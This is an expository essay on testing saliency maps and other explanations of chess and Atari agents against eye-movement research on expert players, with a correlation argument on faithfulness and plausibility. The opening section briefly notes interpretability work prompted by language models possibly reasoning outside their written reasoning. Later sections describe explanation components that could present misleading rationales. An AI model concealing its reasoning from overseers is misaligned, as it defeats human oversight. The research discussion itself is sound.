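# Testing Explanations of Game-Playing AI Against Research on Expert Players

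## Game-playing agents, their explanations and what counts as a real reason

Computer programs play chess, Go and many video games better than any person. Most of the strong ones rely at least partly on neural networks, which consist of millions of numbers adjusted by a training process rather than written by hand, so even the people who built a program often cannot tell why it preferred one move to another. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. Its tools produce explanations of particular choices, such as a chessboard with the important squares coloured in, but researchers rarely have an answer key to check the explanations against. Chess may have something close to one, because psychologists have recorded for decades where strong players look and what they say while they choose a move. A researcher could score a machine's explanation by how well it matches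 those records. The central question is whether findings about experts can stand in for the missing answer key.

These checks also matter outside games. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, describes a growing need to inspect models' internal activity, because models may be doing more of their thinking outside their written reasoning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns this activity into readable English, but the tool's training does not explicitly reward it for describing the activity faithfully.

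### Three accounts of a queen sacrifice

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) shows a chess position in which White plays queen takes h7, giving up the queen. (Players name squares by column letter, a to h, and row number, 1 to 8, counting from White's side.) Stockfish, a free chess engine (a program that plays chess), chose the move.

A master would explain it by narrating the few moves that follow. The black king has to take the queen. The white rook then moves to h5, giving check along the h-file. This is checkmate because White's bishop guards g6, the only square the king could have escaped to.

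A saliency map instead scores each square, piece or pixel by how much it mattered to the choice. For this move, Puri and colleagues' map highlights the white queen, rook and bishop. Those are the right pieces, but the map does not show the order of moves or that the bishop matters because of g6.

The last account is a list of changes that would make Stockfish play a different move. Without the bishop, the king could escape to g6, leaving White a queen down with little to show for it. A black pawn on h6 would block the rook's check. A master would probably not mention that h6 is empty, since any player can see it. The map could not have marked h6, because Puri and colleagues build their maps by removing pieces one at a time, and h6 has no piece to remove. They acknowledge this limitation.

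### The parts of an agent

An agent is a program that chooses moves in a game. It may contain a neural network, a search procedure, or both, and the reasons for its moves can come from any of these parts.

A policy network takes in a position and puts out a probability for every legal move. The example that recurs most in chess research is the network inside Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, a free engine that Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, take apart. For each move *m* the network computes a number *z*(*m*) from its final internal activity on two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. It then turns these numbers into probabilities:

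P(*m*) = exp(*z*(*m*)) / Σ exp(*z*(*k*)), where the sum runs over all legal moves *k*.

One pass through the network is enough to pick a move. Nothing in the process tries the move out first.

A value estimate is a number showing how good a position is for one side. Leela's network outputs the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, computed from the same layers that feed the policy. Stockfish 10, which Puri and colleagues used, scored positions with a heuristic measure.

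Search consists of trying out moves in the program's memory. Stockfish takes a candidate move, then each possible reply, then each answer to that reply, and so on down. It scores the positions at the ends of these lines and carries the scores back up, on the assumption that each side will pick what is best for itself. Write *Q*(*s*, *a*) for the resulting value of move *a* in position *s*. For the queen sacrifice, looking three single moves ahead, the sum is short:

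*Q*(*s*, queen takes h7) = min over Black's replies of (max over White's next moves of the value reached).

Black has only one legal reply, so the minimum is taken over a single case. White can then mate with rook to h5, so the maximum is a win, and the sacrifice is scored as a win. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning lets the engine skip lines that cannot affect the result. Leela's full engine instead uses Monte Carlo tree search. The policy guides which moves to explore, the value estimate scores the positions reached, and over many rounds the search focuses more on moves that have been scoring well.

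The position that determines Stockfish's choice, with the black king on h7 and the white rook on h5, is therefore only in its search, not on the board when it chooses. An explanation that only marks the current board can point to the pieces that will take part, but it cannot show that later position or the many others the engine examined to reject other moves.

Even with the search switched off, not every reason for a move lies in the current position. Leela's network learned from the results of searches by an earlier version, and Jenner and colleagues give evidence that in some tactical positions it represents future moves internally, within a single pass. It also matters which part of the agent an explanation is about. Leela's policy network might favour one move while the full engine, after searching, plays another. A correct explanation of the network's preference would then be a wrong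 explanation of the engine's move. The Atari agents that Puri and colleagues study are simpler in this respect, because a policy network chooses their actions from the screen's pixels, with no search.

### Real reasons as causes

The real reasons for an agent's choice are the features of the position and the internal computations that caused the choice, so that changing them would change it. Suppose the agent plays the move with the highest *Q*(*s*, *a*). A feature of the position is a real reason if altering it produces a position *s*′ in which a different move has the highest value. An internal computation is a real reason if altering it changes the move while the position stays the same. Causes also come in degrees, so if altering a feature cuts a move's probability from 90% to 55% but leaves it the most likely move, it seems sensible to count that feature as part of the reason.

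The definition concerns the choice of move, not the evaluation of the position. In another example from Puri and colleagues, White plays a bishop to b6, where it attacks a black rook on a5 and the black queen on c7, and a white knight on a4 protects it. Without the knight, the bishop move loses much of its value compared with White's other moves. Without White's queen on d1, which plays no part in the tactic, all of White's moves become worse by roughly the same amount, and the bishop move should still come first. The knight is therefore a reason for the move and the white queen is not, although removing the queen changes the evaluation a great deal.

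A black pawn on c6 in the same position is a harder case. Removing it doesn't change the value of the bishop move but improves an alternative move, bishop to b4. Puri and colleagues treat the pawn as irrelevant to the move played, and I doubt many chess teachers would disagree.

Yet if the improvement were large enough to put bishop to b4 ahead, the pawn's presence would be one of the causes of the choice. An agent chooses by comparing moves, so anything that keeps a rival move from ranking first helps cause the choice, even if nobody would think to mention it.

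Applying the definition raises two more complications. First, pieces can be redundant. If two white pieces guarded g6 in the queen sacrifice, removing either would leave the mate intact and removing both would ruin it, so a method that removes one piece at a time would score each as unimportant. Puri and colleagues name this as a weakness of their own maps, which ignore how features depend on each other. Second, the answer depends on how the position is altered. Removing the bishop would refute the sacrifice, but sliding it one square along the diagonal on which it guards g6 would normally leave the sacrifice as strong as before. The guarding of g6 caused the choice, and "the bishop" is shorthand for that.

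### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be convincing without being true. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports the agent's real reasons. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and researchers often measure it as agreement with a human's explanation. The paper is about programs that process language, but its terms also apply to game-playing agents.

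As an example of plausibility without faithfulness, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a program that learned to write explanations from ones written by people. The chess equivalent would be a commentary program that learned from annotated master games and then commented on Stockfish's moves. Its remarks might be excellent chess teaching, but nothing in its construction ties them to what happened inside Stockfish. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are highly plausible but not very faithful. They give the case of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the program's actual reasoning.

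They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies, so for some inputs it will misdescribe what the program did. It is therefore more useful to know how faithful a method is for particular programs and inputs. A saliency map might show Stockfish's reasons fairly well in a short forced mate but poorly in a quiet position, where the choice depends on small differences between many long lines.

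Some tests of faithfulness need no human answer. A saliency map is a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others. A researcher can test that claim by erasure, deleting the highest-scoring parts to see whether the decision changes, or the lowest-scoring parts to see whether it stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this reasoning assumes the parts contribute independently, an assumption they do not necessarily endorse. It would fail, for example, when two pieces guard the same square.

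### The tools under test

Most saliency maps for games use perturbation, in which a program removes a piece or blurs a patch of the screen, runs the agent again, and scores that piece or patch by how much the output changes. Methods differ in which changes they count, and Puri and colleagues count only effects specific to the move being explained. Other maps use gradients, the rates at which a network's output changes as its input changes slightly. Gradient methods require access to the network's internals and do not work on an engine like Stockfish, parts of which have no gradients.

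A probe is a small model trained to detect a named concept, such as "the king is in danger", from a network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the network, but the agent may not use it.

Sparse features come from a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct the first network's activity from a few active features out of a large set. Researchers work out what each feature stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe such features as valuable for studying language models but unwieldy, because a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of feature activations and many features track dull matters such as syntax. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers don't need a second network and can study a network's own neurons directly.

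In an intervention, a researcher deliberately changes something in the position or inside the network and measures how the choice changes. In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White wins by playing a knight to g6; Black's pawn takes it, and rook to h4 is mate. An intervention inside the network can test whether Leela's activity on h4 matters to the knight move. The researcher runs the network on a slightly altered copy of the puzzle, then runs it on the original while copying in the h4 activity from the altered one. If the knight move becomes much less probable, the original activity on h4 carried information that the choice depended on. Of all these tools, interventions come closest to the causal definition of a real reason, because they make the change that the definition describes.

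### Experts as a reference standard

A reference standard is the measurement that researchers treat as the right answer when they score an explanation. A standard based on experts might be an expert map, which records the squares, pieces or pixels that skilled players look at or mark as relevant, a record of what players say while thinking, or a concept from chess teaching. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human-provided answers measure plausibility and should not be used to judge faithfulness, so using experts as the standard needs a defence.

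It also needs a way of deciding who is an expert, and chess has an unusually good one. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, which a federation or website computes from a player's results against rated opponents. If player A has rating *R*(A) and player B has rating *R*(B), the formula predicts A's average score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

*E*(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*(B) − *R*(A)) / 400)).

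Players with equal ratings each have a predicted score of ½. A player with a 200-point lead has a predicted score of about 0.76, and one with a 400-point lead about 0.91. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and predicted scores, so a win over a much stronger player raises the rating more than a win over a weaker one. Roughly, a player rated 1600 is a solid club player, and one rated 2200 is around master level. The international chess federation requires a rating of 2500 for the grandmaster title.

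Chess ratings are meaningful only relative to others in the same pool of players, so it is risky to compare people and programs by rating alone. Jenner and colleagues report that Leela's policy network, without search, reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, but a Lichess rating is not equivalent to a tournament rating. A rating also does not show how a player chooses moves. A grandmaster and a network with the same rating in the same pool win about equally often against the same opponents, but they may do so for quite different reasons.

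## What agreement with experts can and cannot show

Scoring an explanation against experts measures how well it matches the experts, but researchers want to know how well it matches the agent. The score is evidence of that only if the experts and the agent depend on much the same features of a position. Simple mathematics shows how close that resemblance has to be.

### Three maps of one position

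Each of the 64 squares in a chess position can be given three numbers. The expert map, H, might record the share of time that strong players spend looking at each square, or the share of players who mark it as relevant. The explanation, E, contains the scores from a saliency map. The causal map, C, records how much the agent's choice depends on each square, for example how far the probability of its move falls when a researcher changes the square's contents.

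A correlation, written r, measures how closely two maps rise and fall together across the squares. It runs from −1 for exact opposites, through 0 for no linear relation, to 1 for a perfect match. Comparing explanations with experts gives r(H, E), but the aim is to find r(E, C), which is one way to measure faithfulness. The third correlation, r(H, C), measures how closely the agent's real reasons resemble the experts', and a study that only compares explanations with experts does not measure it.

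A saliency map can match experts' judgments and still be wrong about the network. In the queen sacrifice on h7, experts would mark White's bishop because it guards the king's only escape square. But a policy network might play the same move by following a cruder rule, giving up the queen beside the king whenever a rook can reach the open file. The bishop would then have no influence on the choice, so a map that marked it would be wrong.

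### The correlation bound

Call the three correlations a = r(H, E), b = r(H, C) and x = r(E, C). Together they form a correlation matrix:

| | H | E | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1 | a | b |
| E | a | 1 | x |
| C | b | x | 1 |

Rescale each map to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Each eigenvalue of the matrix is then the variance of some weighted sum of the three maps, and a variance cannot be negative. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so it cannot be negative either:

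1 + 2abx − a² − b² − x² ≥ 0.

Rearranging gives (x − ab)² ≤ (1 − a²)(1 − b²), and therefore

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) ≤ x ≤ ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

For positive a and b, the lower end is above zero only if a² + b² exceeds 1. If a and b are equal, each has to be above about 0.71.

Suppose a is 0.8, an impressive match with experts. If b is also 0.8, then ab is 0.64 and the square root is 0.36, so x lies between 0.28 and 1, and the explanation must be at least somewhat faithful. If b is only 0.3, then ab is 0.24 and the square root is about 0.57, so x lies between about −0.33 and 0.81. The explanation might be largely right about the agent or might tend to mark the wrong squares. If b could be anything, a match of 0.8 rules out no value of x.

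A post on the forum LessWrong, *when is correlation transitive*, proves the same bound by a route that shows where the uncertainty comes from. Split the explanation into a part proportional to the expert map and a leftover part U, and split the causal map in the same way with a leftover part V. Then

x = ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) · r(U, V).

U contains whatever the explanation marks that we would not expect from experts, and V contains whatever is peculiar to the agent. Comparing the explanation with experts does not show whether U and V match. The post also proves that x would be ab on average if the maps were random in a suitable sense, but explanation methods are not random. A good method computes its map from the agent, so U should resemble V. If designers tuned the method to please people, U may be little more than noise.

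In ordinary data, one variable can correlate positively with a second, and the second with a third, without the first correlating positively with the third. Among the films in *Paradoxes in Film Ratings*, newer films tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.51) and longer films tended to have higher ratings (0.32), but newer films tended to have slightly lower ratings (−0.15, weak enough to be chance).

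The bound requires all three correlations to come from the same positions and the same expert map. It also holds for averages over many positions if each average uses the same positions. *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) applies this kind of reasoning to variables from separate studies. That is riskier here because b might be high in one set of positions, such as mating puzzles, and low in another, such as quiet endgames. Many researchers report the overlap between highlighted areas instead of a correlation. The formula does not cover overlap scores, but the same gap in the inference remains.

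### The case against human approval

Jacovi and Goldberg reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness because anyone who understood the program well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also object to human-provided answers because these reflect what the program should do, whereas an explanation method has to work for wrong decisions as well as right ones. For example, when a chess engine blunders a rook, strong players will look at the enemy piece that can now capture it. The engine probably blundered because that threat had too little influence on its choice. A faithful map would not highlight the enemy piece, and would therefore score lower when compared with where the players looked.

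An explanation can also make its users more successful without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better because they would trust the sensible-looking highlights, but every highlight would be a false account of the program's reasoning.

Training a program on human explanations can create the same problem inside the program. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses systems in which one component selects some words from a text and another makes a decision using only those words. If the selector learned to copy human highlights, it could decide the answer from one word, then pass on a different word that looks more like a human's choice and leads the second component to the same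 answer. In one of the paper's examples, a film review mentions Iran and then expresses disappointment at how short the film is. The selector could decide from "Iran" and pass on "disappointed".

These arguments count most heavily against asking people to rate explanations. An expert map recorded before anyone saw the explanation is not a judgement of it, and would still be informative if b were high. With a game-playing agent, a researcher can recover at least part of C by changing the position and running the agent again, so Jacovi and Goldberg are too pessimistic about such agents when they add that nobody can obtain the right answers about a program's reasoning.

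The confusion they describe is easy to repeat. Aziz (2026), in *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, had eight people rate explanations of 100 hate-speech classifications and found almost no correlation (below 0.03) between their ratings of faithfulness and the "ground-truth" faithfulness. But Aziz defined the ground truth using words that other people had marked as hateful. The result therefore shows that the raters' impressions did not track those markings, but not whether they tracked what the classifier based its decisions on.

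### When plausibility becomes the target

Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (XAI means explainable AI), extend the case against plausibility from evaluation to the choice of explanation methods. They cite a review of papers proposing new methods, in which plausibility was the most common criterion, used by 68 of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation.

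Part of their argument is a causal diagram in which the faithfulness score depends on the explanation and the program, and the plausibility score depends on the explanation and a human's answer. They argue that once the explanation is fixed, plausibility carries no further information about faithfulness. That follows only if nothing else connects the human's answer to the program. In chess, the rules connect them by shaping both what a master notices and what an engine has to take into account. Whether that link is strong enough is a question about b that the diagram cannot settle.

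Their practical warning doesn't depend on the diagram. If developers hold the program fixed and pick the explanation method with the highest plausibility, they will also get more convincing explanations for its mistakes. Jin and colleagues call a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction misleading. Across 16 methods applied to brain-tumour scans, those with higher average plausibility gave a larger share of misleading explanations. This result is nearly guaranteed, since raising plausibility for all predictions raises it for wrong ones too. A misleading explanation in their sense can still be faithful, and the harm depends on how people act on it. In data from 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 scans with a program's help, the average plausibility rating was 6.5 out of 10 when the surgeon's final decision agreed with the program and 3.8 when it did not. Some of those surgeons would have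 agreed anyway, so the figures are only indirect evidence that plausible maps persuade people.

Jin and colleagues also compared twelve methods on the brain scans and on knee scans. The methods' plausibility scores on the two tasks were only moderately correlated, so a method that matches masters better than other methods in tactical puzzles may not do so in endgames.

### Studies that measure both properties

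Several recent studies score explanations on both plausibility and faithfulness. *LExT* (2025) does so for language models answering medical questions. Llama and Gemma did well on both, while BioMistral, a medical model, gave explanations that were highly plausible but weak on faithfulness. Finding such a model in so small a group suggests that plausibility is not a safe stand-in for faithfulness.

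In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) ran a more controlled experiment. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained image classifiers to name the garment. They also added shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner or a type of background that usually appeared with a particular garment. Because they built the images, they knew which pixels belonged to the garment (the equivalent of H), and they could show a classifier the garment alone or the shortcut alone to see which it relied on.

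Some classifiers received extra training that pushed their saliency maps towards the garment. This raised the garment's share of the maps' total score by up to 14 percentage points on average, but it raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the shortcuts no longer predicted the answer. Training on images of the garment alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points and did more to shift what the classifiers relied on, but it improved plausibility less. In one setting with the coloured square, combining the methods improved accuracy, reliance on the garment and plausibility, but reduced faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps had shifted towards the garment more than the classifier had.

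For some of the classifiers without extra training, the saliency maps highlighted the coloured square. These maps looked wrong but were faithful. As the link between background and garment grew stronger in the training images, the classifiers relied more on the background and less on the garment. The task and the human answer stayed the same, so b depends on how a program was trained as well as on what it was trained to do.

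The experiment did not use game-playing agents, and training a program to produce plausible maps is a harsher test than comparing finished maps with experts. But the experiment shows that maps can become considerably more plausible without a matching change in what the program bases its decisions on.

### Does the game force shared reasons?

Defenders of expert maps can reply that chess leaves less room for such gaps than clothing pictures do. If a position has only one winning line, all sound players may have to depend on the same pieces. For example, the queen sacrifice on h7 wins with the bishop on the board and loses without it. Any person, network or search procedure that chooses correctly in both positions must play the sacrifice only when the bishop is there. Removing the bishop therefore changes the choice, which by definition makes the bishop a real reason for it.

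The argument is sound, but it depends on the agent playing correctly in two positions. Finding the right move in the original position proves much less, because the network with the crude rule would also find the winning sacrifice there. It would then play the same sacrifice in the altered position, where the missing bishop makes it a blunder. To rule out the shortcut, a researcher has to test the agent on the altered position, which is a perturbation test.

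A more general version of the reply comes from research that compares artificial networks with brains. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) formalize the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions are likely to be similar. They prove that if two networks of similar design solve the same task, and a linear formula converts one network's activity into the other's at two neighbouring layers, then every unit the first network uses for the task has a counterpart in the second. They also prove that similarity at the last layer implies similarity at earlier layers. This second result applies to networks with no spare parts, on tasks hard enough to need every part.

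Experts and chess engines are far from meeting these conditions. A grandmaster's brain and Leela's network do not share a design, Stockfish relies heavily on search, and nobody has shown that either engine is minimal. The theorems also concern internal activity, not which squares matter. They measure how "hard" a task is by how many units it forces a network to use. A single puzzle can baffle people and still constrain a network very little. The constraint comes from having to play well across a vast range of positions.

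The Atari game Pong shows what happens when the range is narrow. Two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a program moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents had learned to position their own paddle based on where the opponent's was instead of where the ball was. The agents scored well and their saliency maps looked sensible. When the researchers hid the opponent, an agent could no longer catch the ball.

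Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, note that such maps highlight the ball and both paddles, roughly as a person would expect. The maps were partly accurate, since the opponent's paddle did matter. But they did not show that the agent was using that paddle to work out where the ball was, and a good match with human attention would have made that reliance harder to notice.

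Blüml and colleagues then looked for shortcuts in other Atari games by making them easier, for example by stopping the traffic in a game where a chicken crosses a road. More than 120 people practised a game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both the original and a changed version. Average human scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the agent that coped best among those playing from pixels, lost more than half its performance in 10 of them. A fall in score does not identify the shortcut, and an unfamiliar screen may account for some of the falls. Still, agents that acted for the same reasons as people should not have done so badly on easier versions.

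So the reply works for agents that have played well in close variants of a position, and strong chess engines encounter a great many variants. It works best for short forced wins and is much weaker for positions with several good moves, where two sound players can depend on different pieces. It also doesn't rule out extra dependencies. An agent's move might depend on the bishop and also on a pawn that no expert would mark.

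### Calibrating expert maps by intervention

Researchers could measure b by using interventions to build C for a sample of positions and correlating it with the expert map. Experts could then serve as a convenient reference standard for explanation methods in other positions of the same kind.

When a is 0.8, the bound guarantees that x is at least 0.5 only if b is at least about 0.92. Agreement with experts may also fail to show which of two methods is more faithful. If b is 0.8 and the methods match the experts at 0.8 and 0.6, the first method's faithfulness lies between 0.28 and 1 and the second's between 0 and 0.96, so the second could be more faithful.

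*Qualitative Evaluation of Associations by the Transitivity of the Association Signs* (2014) sets out when the direction of an association carries over from one pair of variables to another. If E and C are independent given H, and C depends linearly on H, then x equals ab exactly. The ranking is then always right when b is positive, because the method closest to the experts is also the most faithful. But this independence means that the explanations carry no information about the agent beyond what the expert map supplies, so any method worth having would violate it.

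A better calibration would test the ranking directly. Researchers could score a dozen methods against both H and C on the sample, and use experts for later comparisons only if both rank the methods in the same order. They would have to repeat the check for each new agent and type of position, because b can change with training, as it did in Dembinsky and colleagues' classifiers. They would also have to stop using the standard once developers began tuning methods to match it.

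C also has problems. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) points out that the results of perturbation tests depend on the size of the altered patches and on what replaces them. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that published criteria can rank the same two explanations differently. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this by defining an explanation as faithful if it predicts the effects of a stated family of interventions to within a stated tolerance. In chess, that family could be the removal of single pieces, in which case the claim of faithfulness would not cover moving pieces or removing two at once.

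On the sample, researchers can compare E with C without using experts. Calibration is therefore worth the effort only if they will use the expert map where interventions are impractical or impossible, for instance when a company lets outsiders see its agent's moves and explanations but not run the agent on positions of their own.

### Disagreement as a reason to look closer

Expert maps can also serve the more modest purpose of helping analysts find unusual cases, which does not require b to be high. *Shared Interest* (2021) compares saliency maps with human annotations across large sets of examples and sorts the results into eight patterns, ranging from close agreement with people to apparent reliance on irrelevant parts of the input. An analyst can then go straight to the unusual cases instead of checking every example. In chess, these might be positions where the saliency map gives most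 of its weight to a corner of the board that masters ignore.

An explanation may fail to match experts' reasons because it is wrong, because the agent has unusual reasons, or because the experts missed something. If an intervention test has already shown the explanation to be faithful, the bound helps to separate these causes. Suppose x is 0.9 and the match with experts, a, is only 0.1. The same formula, with the roles exchanged, puts b between about −0.34 and 0.52, so the agent's reasons must differ considerably from the experts'. The position then deserves a closer look, because the agent may have found an idea that people overlooked or may be relying on a shortcut. For the same reason, Jin and colleagues value implausible explanations of correct decisions as possible signs of bias or new knowledge.

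An analyst who inspects only the cases that differ from human attention will overlook shortcuts that happen to look sensible. The Pong maps marked the ball and both paddles, so such an analyst would probably have passed over them.

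## Eye-movement experiments on strong chess players

The most direct way to build an expert map is to record where strong players look while they choose a move. The eye crosses a board in jumps, pausing for roughly a quarter of a second between them. An eye tracker records the position and length of each pause, called a fixation. Adding up the fixation time on each square gives one version of H, the expert map. But using a gaze map to learn about an agent's reasons requires an additional assumption, that gaze reflects the players' own reasons.

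### Memory for real and random positions

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot began this line of research in the 1940s by asking what separates masters from weaker players. He found no large differences in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. He did find a difference when he showed players an unfamiliar position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters and grandmasters typically placed 23 or 24 of 25 pieces correctly.

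Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with three players. After five seconds with a position from the middle of a game, a master placed about 16 pieces correctly, a strong club player about eight and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed randomly, the master's advantage vanished, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions. Later researchers found a very small advantage for experts even on random boards. Reingold, Charness and colleagues, in *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players* (2001), attributed this advantage to familiar groupings of pieces that occur by chance.

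Chase and Simon's explanation is that masters remember chunks, groups of pieces that they recognise as a unit, such as a castled king with the pawns in front of it. Short-term memory has room for only a few items, but each of a master's items holds more pieces. Chase and Simon timed how quickly the players put pieces down and treated a pause of more than two seconds as the boundary between chunks. In middlegame positions the master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces, against 2.6 for the club player and 2.4 for the beginner. The theory implied that all three would recall about the same number of chunks, but the master recalled more chunks as well as larger ones.

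Researchers later added templates to the theory. *Mechanisms and Neural Basis of Object and Pattern Recognition* (Bilalić, Langner and colleagues, 2010) describes a template as having a large chunk at its core and slots that the player fills with details that vary from game to game. *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing* (Reingold and Sheridan, 2023) cites a fairly recent estimate that an expert has about 300,000 chunks in memory.

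If this theory is right, strong players attend to configurations of pieces, whereas most saliency maps score one piece or square at a time. Their gaze would also be harder to interpret. Chase and Simon warned that eye movements show only the general area a player is looking at, not which pieces the player takes in or what information the player draws from them.

### How much a player sees in one fixation

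Reingold and colleagues measured the difference between where players look and what they see. They showed 8 experts (average rating 2278), 8 intermediate players and 16 novices a position with 20 pieces. Every second the screen went blank for a moment, and one piece switched between its original type and another until the player spotted it. People are surprisingly bad at noticing such changes when a blank separates the two pictures.

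In most trials the players could see only the pieces inside a circular window that followed their eyes, while grey blobs hid the rest. The computer enlarged the window when a player was slower than a benchmark speed and shrank it when the player was faster. The benchmark was set with the whole board visible. The size at which the window settled was taken as the player's visual span, the area from which a person can take in useful information during one fixation.

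The experts had a far larger visual span than anyone else on real positions, but the groups no longer differed when the researchers shuffled the pieces among the same occupied squares. The experts' wider span therefore comes from knowing chess rather than from better eyesight.

In a second experiment, 40 other players judged whether a black king was in check on a 3×3 board. Each trial began with the player looking at the central square, which was always empty. Experts answered without moving their eyes in 15.9% of trials, compared with 2.6% for intermediates and 1.6% for novices. When experts did move their eyes, a larger share of their fixations fell between the pieces.

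A gaze map of one of those trials in which the player's eyes did not move would put all its weight on an empty square in the middle and none on the king or the attacker, even though the answer depended only on those two pieces. A perfectly accurate account of the player's reasons would therefore match the map very poorly.

*A Role of Peripheral Vision in Chess?* (de Winter, Koelmans and colleagues, 2023) later tested how much of the board players need to see at once. Five experts, five intermediates and five novices studied positions for 20 seconds through a moving window and then rebuilt them. With a window less than two squares across, experts placed 39% of the pieces correctly and novices 21%. With a window about 3.7 squares across, experts reached 74%, close to the 81% they managed with the whole board in view. Novices reached only 34% with the larger window and did no better with the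 full board. These percentages are rough because each group had only five players. De Winter and colleagues also caution against inferring visual span from them, because experts may have used general knowledge to work out where unseen pieces had to be.

### Relevant pieces and empty squares

In 2001, Neil Charness and colleagues studied how players choose a move, rather than how they rebuild a position, by asking 12 experts and 12 intermediates for the best move in five positions. The experts had an average rating of 2238 and the intermediates 1786, so even the weaker group were decent club players. Sheridan and Reingold (2014) summarise the main result in *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information*. A greater proportion of the experts' fixations fell on pieces relevant to the best move, and this difference appeared within the first five fixations, or little more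 than a second. The experts also looked at empty squares more often than the intermediates.

Those two findings fit together if experts often look between pieces to take in several at once, and choose the relevant ones when they look straight at a piece. But experts can also look at an empty square because the square itself matters. In the queen sacrifice on h7, a master might look at g6 to make sure that the king cannot escape. The eye tracker would record the same thing, a look at an empty square, if the master were looking at an unimportant square halfway between two pieces to see both.

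Puri and colleagues' saliency maps cannot mark empty squares, where many of the experts' fixations land. To score the maps against the eye-movement data, a researcher would have to discard those fixations or assign them to nearby pieces. Either choice could change which explanation method scores best.

The preference for empty squares also depends on the problem. Küchelmann, Velentzas and colleagues (2024), in *Expertise-dependent visuocognitive performance of chess players in mating tasks*, gave 58 players eye-tracking glasses and a real chessboard. The players had up to 150 seconds to solve each of eleven problems, which ran from mate in one to mate in six. These are the percentages of all fixations that fell on empty squares:

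| Problems | Experts | Intermediates | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 51 | 51 |
| Medium | 72 | 57 | 58 |
| Difficult | 49 | 51 | 50 |

On the difficult problems, experts still looked at empty squares more than the others did in the opening seconds, but this difference disappeared when measured over the whole trial. Experts took about 13 seconds over an easy problem and 99 over a difficult one. The difference probably disappeared because they spent most of those 99 seconds working through variations, which requires looking at many parts of the board.

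Küchelmann and colleagues also counted fixations on the squares most directly involved in the mate: those of the attacked king and the attacking pieces, and the squares those pieces would move to. During the first five seconds of medium problems, experts averaged 3.9 such fixations and novices 2.6, but the groups did not differ on easy problems. Knowing where to look in a mate in one evidently takes little expertise, so easy puzzles may not need expert maps.

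Researchers have to decide which part of a trial's eye movements to use. Those from the first few seconds mostly reflect what a player recognises at sight, so they could be the fairer comparison for a policy network that makes a single pass. A fixation map of the whole trial also includes pieces that the player examined while rejecting other moves. These can be real reasons for the player's choice too, but they can easily obscure the few pieces that make the winning move work.

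### A bishop changed to a knight

Players might look at the relevant pieces for reasons unrelated to the best move, such as the pieces being near the centre or in a crowded part of the board. Sheridan and Reingold designed an experiment to rule this out.

The researchers made two versions of each of eight problems. The versions differed in only one piece, a bishop in the first and a knight in the second, and this changed which part of the board contained the best move. In the bishop version of one problem, White's best move was rook to a8, checkmate, and the relevant squares were on the left. In the knight version, the best move was knight to f4, and the relevant squares were on the right. Each region was relevant in one version and irrelevant in the other, so differences in board position, number of pieces and visual prominence balanced out across the experiment.

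Seventeen experts and 24 novices took part. The experts' Canadian ratings averaged 2223 and ranged from 1876 to 2580, and the novices were unrated club players. Each player saw only one version of each problem and had up to three minutes to choose White's move. Experts found the best move in 93% of trials and novices in 52%.

The main measure was the first dwell, the time from when the eyes first enter a region until they leave it. Experts' first dwell was longer in the relevant region than in the irrelevant one (2.19 fixations against 1.39), while novices showed no real difference (2.05 against 1.98). Over the whole trial, both groups spent more time on the relevant region.

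An analysis of the first five fixations showed the same pattern. Experts spent more time on the relevant region than on the irrelevant one, and the gap grew with each fixation, while novices did not yet favor either region. Experts can reach an important area even sooner than this suggests. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, a study of how a familiar idea can keep players from seeing a better one, found that experts first looked at the region under study 407 milliseconds after the board appeared, and novices after 719.

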